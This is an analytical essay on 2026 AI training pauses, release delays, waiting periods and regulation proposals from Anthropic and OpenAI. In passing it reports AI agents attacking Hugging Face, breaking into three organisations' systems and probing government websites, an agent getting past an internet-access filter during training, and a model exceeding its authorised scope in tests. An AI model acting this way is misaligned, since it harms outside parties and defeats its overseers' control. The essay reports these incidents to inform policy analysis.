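On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding." It also does little to slow AI development, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules don't limit how fast it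 moves.

China's foreign ministry also rejected a slowdown, but the two governments kept talking. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The contacts continued through a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 10 November and a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They produced agreement on the incident channel, on exchanges about testing and on keeping humans in major military decisions, none of which limits how fast either country may develop AI.

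In September Amodei had ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest, and these belong near the easy end. The exchanges on testing could still help with a later pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, two companies that disagree about the danger can't agree to go slowly even if inspection is perfect. Shared test results might narrow such a disagreement between governments, if each believes the other's results.

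A president might refuse to slow down because he thinks the danger is small, or because he fears it but won't stop before China does, so a refusal alone doesn't show which game his government is playing. Trump's description of AI warnings as a "hoax" points to the first reason, which is closer to the game of deadlock.

### Stops that followed accidents

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. Brockman says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that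 OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on securing its systems.

The September halt was broader. On the 20th, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that OpenAI itself would judge.

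Days later, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company's researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic had paused less of its work. In July it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. By the end of August it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

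| Company and step | What preceded it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | The company's view that the model was too dangerous for the public | General release | February to June |
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
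| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape from internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident of its safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | The October release | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

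These cases show that a company can stop alone. But a company has more reason to stop after an accident. If its agents have just broken into someone else's computers, it also risks lawsuits, new rules and lost customers by carrying on. The stops of August and September are therefore weak evidence that a company would give up a lead when nothing has gone wrong. The delay of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, is better evidence. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post.

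None of the companies presented its stop as a response to a rival's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown.

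### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. He announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January." Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he promised to extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

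Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others, including some who had led work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It was also holding back some newer models from general release until its programs for detecting misuse improved.

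*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival but only 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, so American competitors are the bigger obstacle to a delay this short.

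The delay may have only a tiny effect on dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included the delay in its model of AI progress and got a median result of two to three days, Lifland reports, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research and development continue in the meantime. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei concedes in a note that smaller experiments are still running and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

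These two assessments are compatible, because a product can reach customers six weeks late while the research that leads to its successors loses only a few days. The product delay matters more to Anthropic's competitors, while the research delay matters more to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

In November METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, the company would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far as in the previous year, even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress.

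### How outsiders could know that it happened

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the public statement as cover to keep racing, somebody inside the company would report it.

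Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, provides some better evidence. In it, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. This was probably the same delay. Anthropic gave security as the reason and listed such delays among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, accepts that something must have changed, because a false statement in a prospectus would put the company at legal risk.

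Schelling's point about the right to be sued applies only partly here. By selling shares, Anthropic gave investors a way to punish it for lying about a delay. They have no similar claim if it tells the truth and ends the delay early, and they might even benefit if it does.

Embedded evaluators could check such dates, and Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Coe and Vaynman described the same trade-off between access and secrecy in arms control.

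### Waiting periods

Anthropic's other new restriction is a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

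He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the wait considerably. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't think AI can do this yet.

How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the researchers can go on using. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast, a wait of *T* days costs *T*(1 − 1/*k*) days of work at the new speed:

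| Gain in research speed from the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 day | 8 days |
| 50 per cent | 5 days | 30 days |
| 100 per cent | 7 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore slows development only a little while AI helps slightly with research, and more as self-improvement speeds up, which is useful in a rule meant to act as a brake. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI, so the rule also acts on the main cause of that acceleration.

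The AI Futures Project modelled both versions of the rule, on the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, and only if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland supports the idea and thinks the shorter wait is useful practice, but he wants a longer one.

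The obvious weakness of the 14-day rule is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," which he made while arguing for legislation.

### The law Amodei wants

The proposed law would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it, and to admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block releases, and the added power over training and internal use fills the largest gap in that plan.

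He would limit the overall pace by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the levels, and he doesn't suggest any himself. Lifland prefers the kind of cap on research computing that Larsen and Dean proposed. Auditors could use records to check compliance with such a cap, whereas an official who blocks a model must defend a judgement about how dangerous it is. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputes over such judgements, because so little is known about how to assess the risk. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts it more than the companies.

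thezvi worries about the risk assessments, which are useful only if companies take them seriously. He can't see how to write a requirement that a company determined to evade it would find difficult. Anthropic, he notes, already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law alongside the policy it really works by.

Six weeks before the essay, Politico reported on a much weaker bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Under that draft, as Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law, and Amodei now says federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.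 He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been what the company thought could pass. A bill with the essay's limits would be better evidence of the company's position than the essay is.

### OpenAI proposes a ceiling on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Some of the press treated it as a reply to Amodei.

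The statement contains two principles. The first is that there should be a limit, which can rise over time, on how much smarter than people AI becomes, because even a system that shares human aims could slip out of control if nobody understood it. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor what a model is doing. Brockman has explained why this is becoming difficult. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but newer models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

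OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promises to publish its progress.

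This is the kind of measurable stand-in that Schelling recommended, but companies can't yet compare their scores because, as Pachocki acknowledges, laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One difference is that models don't all split text into the same pieces. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by agreeing on a test text and a common unit. A harder problem is that a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example by getting access to better tools, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

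The statement gives no numbers or dates, and it sets out no consequences for a company that passes a threshold too early. OpenAI also doesn't promise in it to match Anthropic's delay. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they ask other developers to commit to the same. This commitment has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside for a safer project, because a company can always decide that it is still in control.

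But OpenAI also describes the assurance game problem from its own experience. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost." Common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind.

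### What the delays cost

OpenAI has not put a figure on that cost. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. That could hurt its revenue, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of it in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it trains models on them. It can use idle chips to serve customers, though, so delaying a training run doesn't waste all of that money.

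Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. Investors had also known since October that a delay of more than a month was likely.

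Anthropic's founders are in any case free to displease shareholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that a special class of share will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. It also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay and the 14-day rule go only a little beyond that. The article notes that the prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

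### Would Amodei join a pause that included everyone?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This conditional pause depends on his own company's opinion, and thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

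A verified pause that included China would remove the first reason but not the other two. thezvi has therefore asked Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and presumes that he would not. At Davos in January, Amodei had said that he would prefer to slow down or pause if everyone did. Inspection and a deal with China could change his answer if only the first reason matters, but if the other two are enough on their own, they would not end his deadlock with the people who want a pause.

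Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes as though the right choices at home could make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, stopping first would cause the United States to lose only as much time as the negotiations took, but China would have a reason to prolong them.
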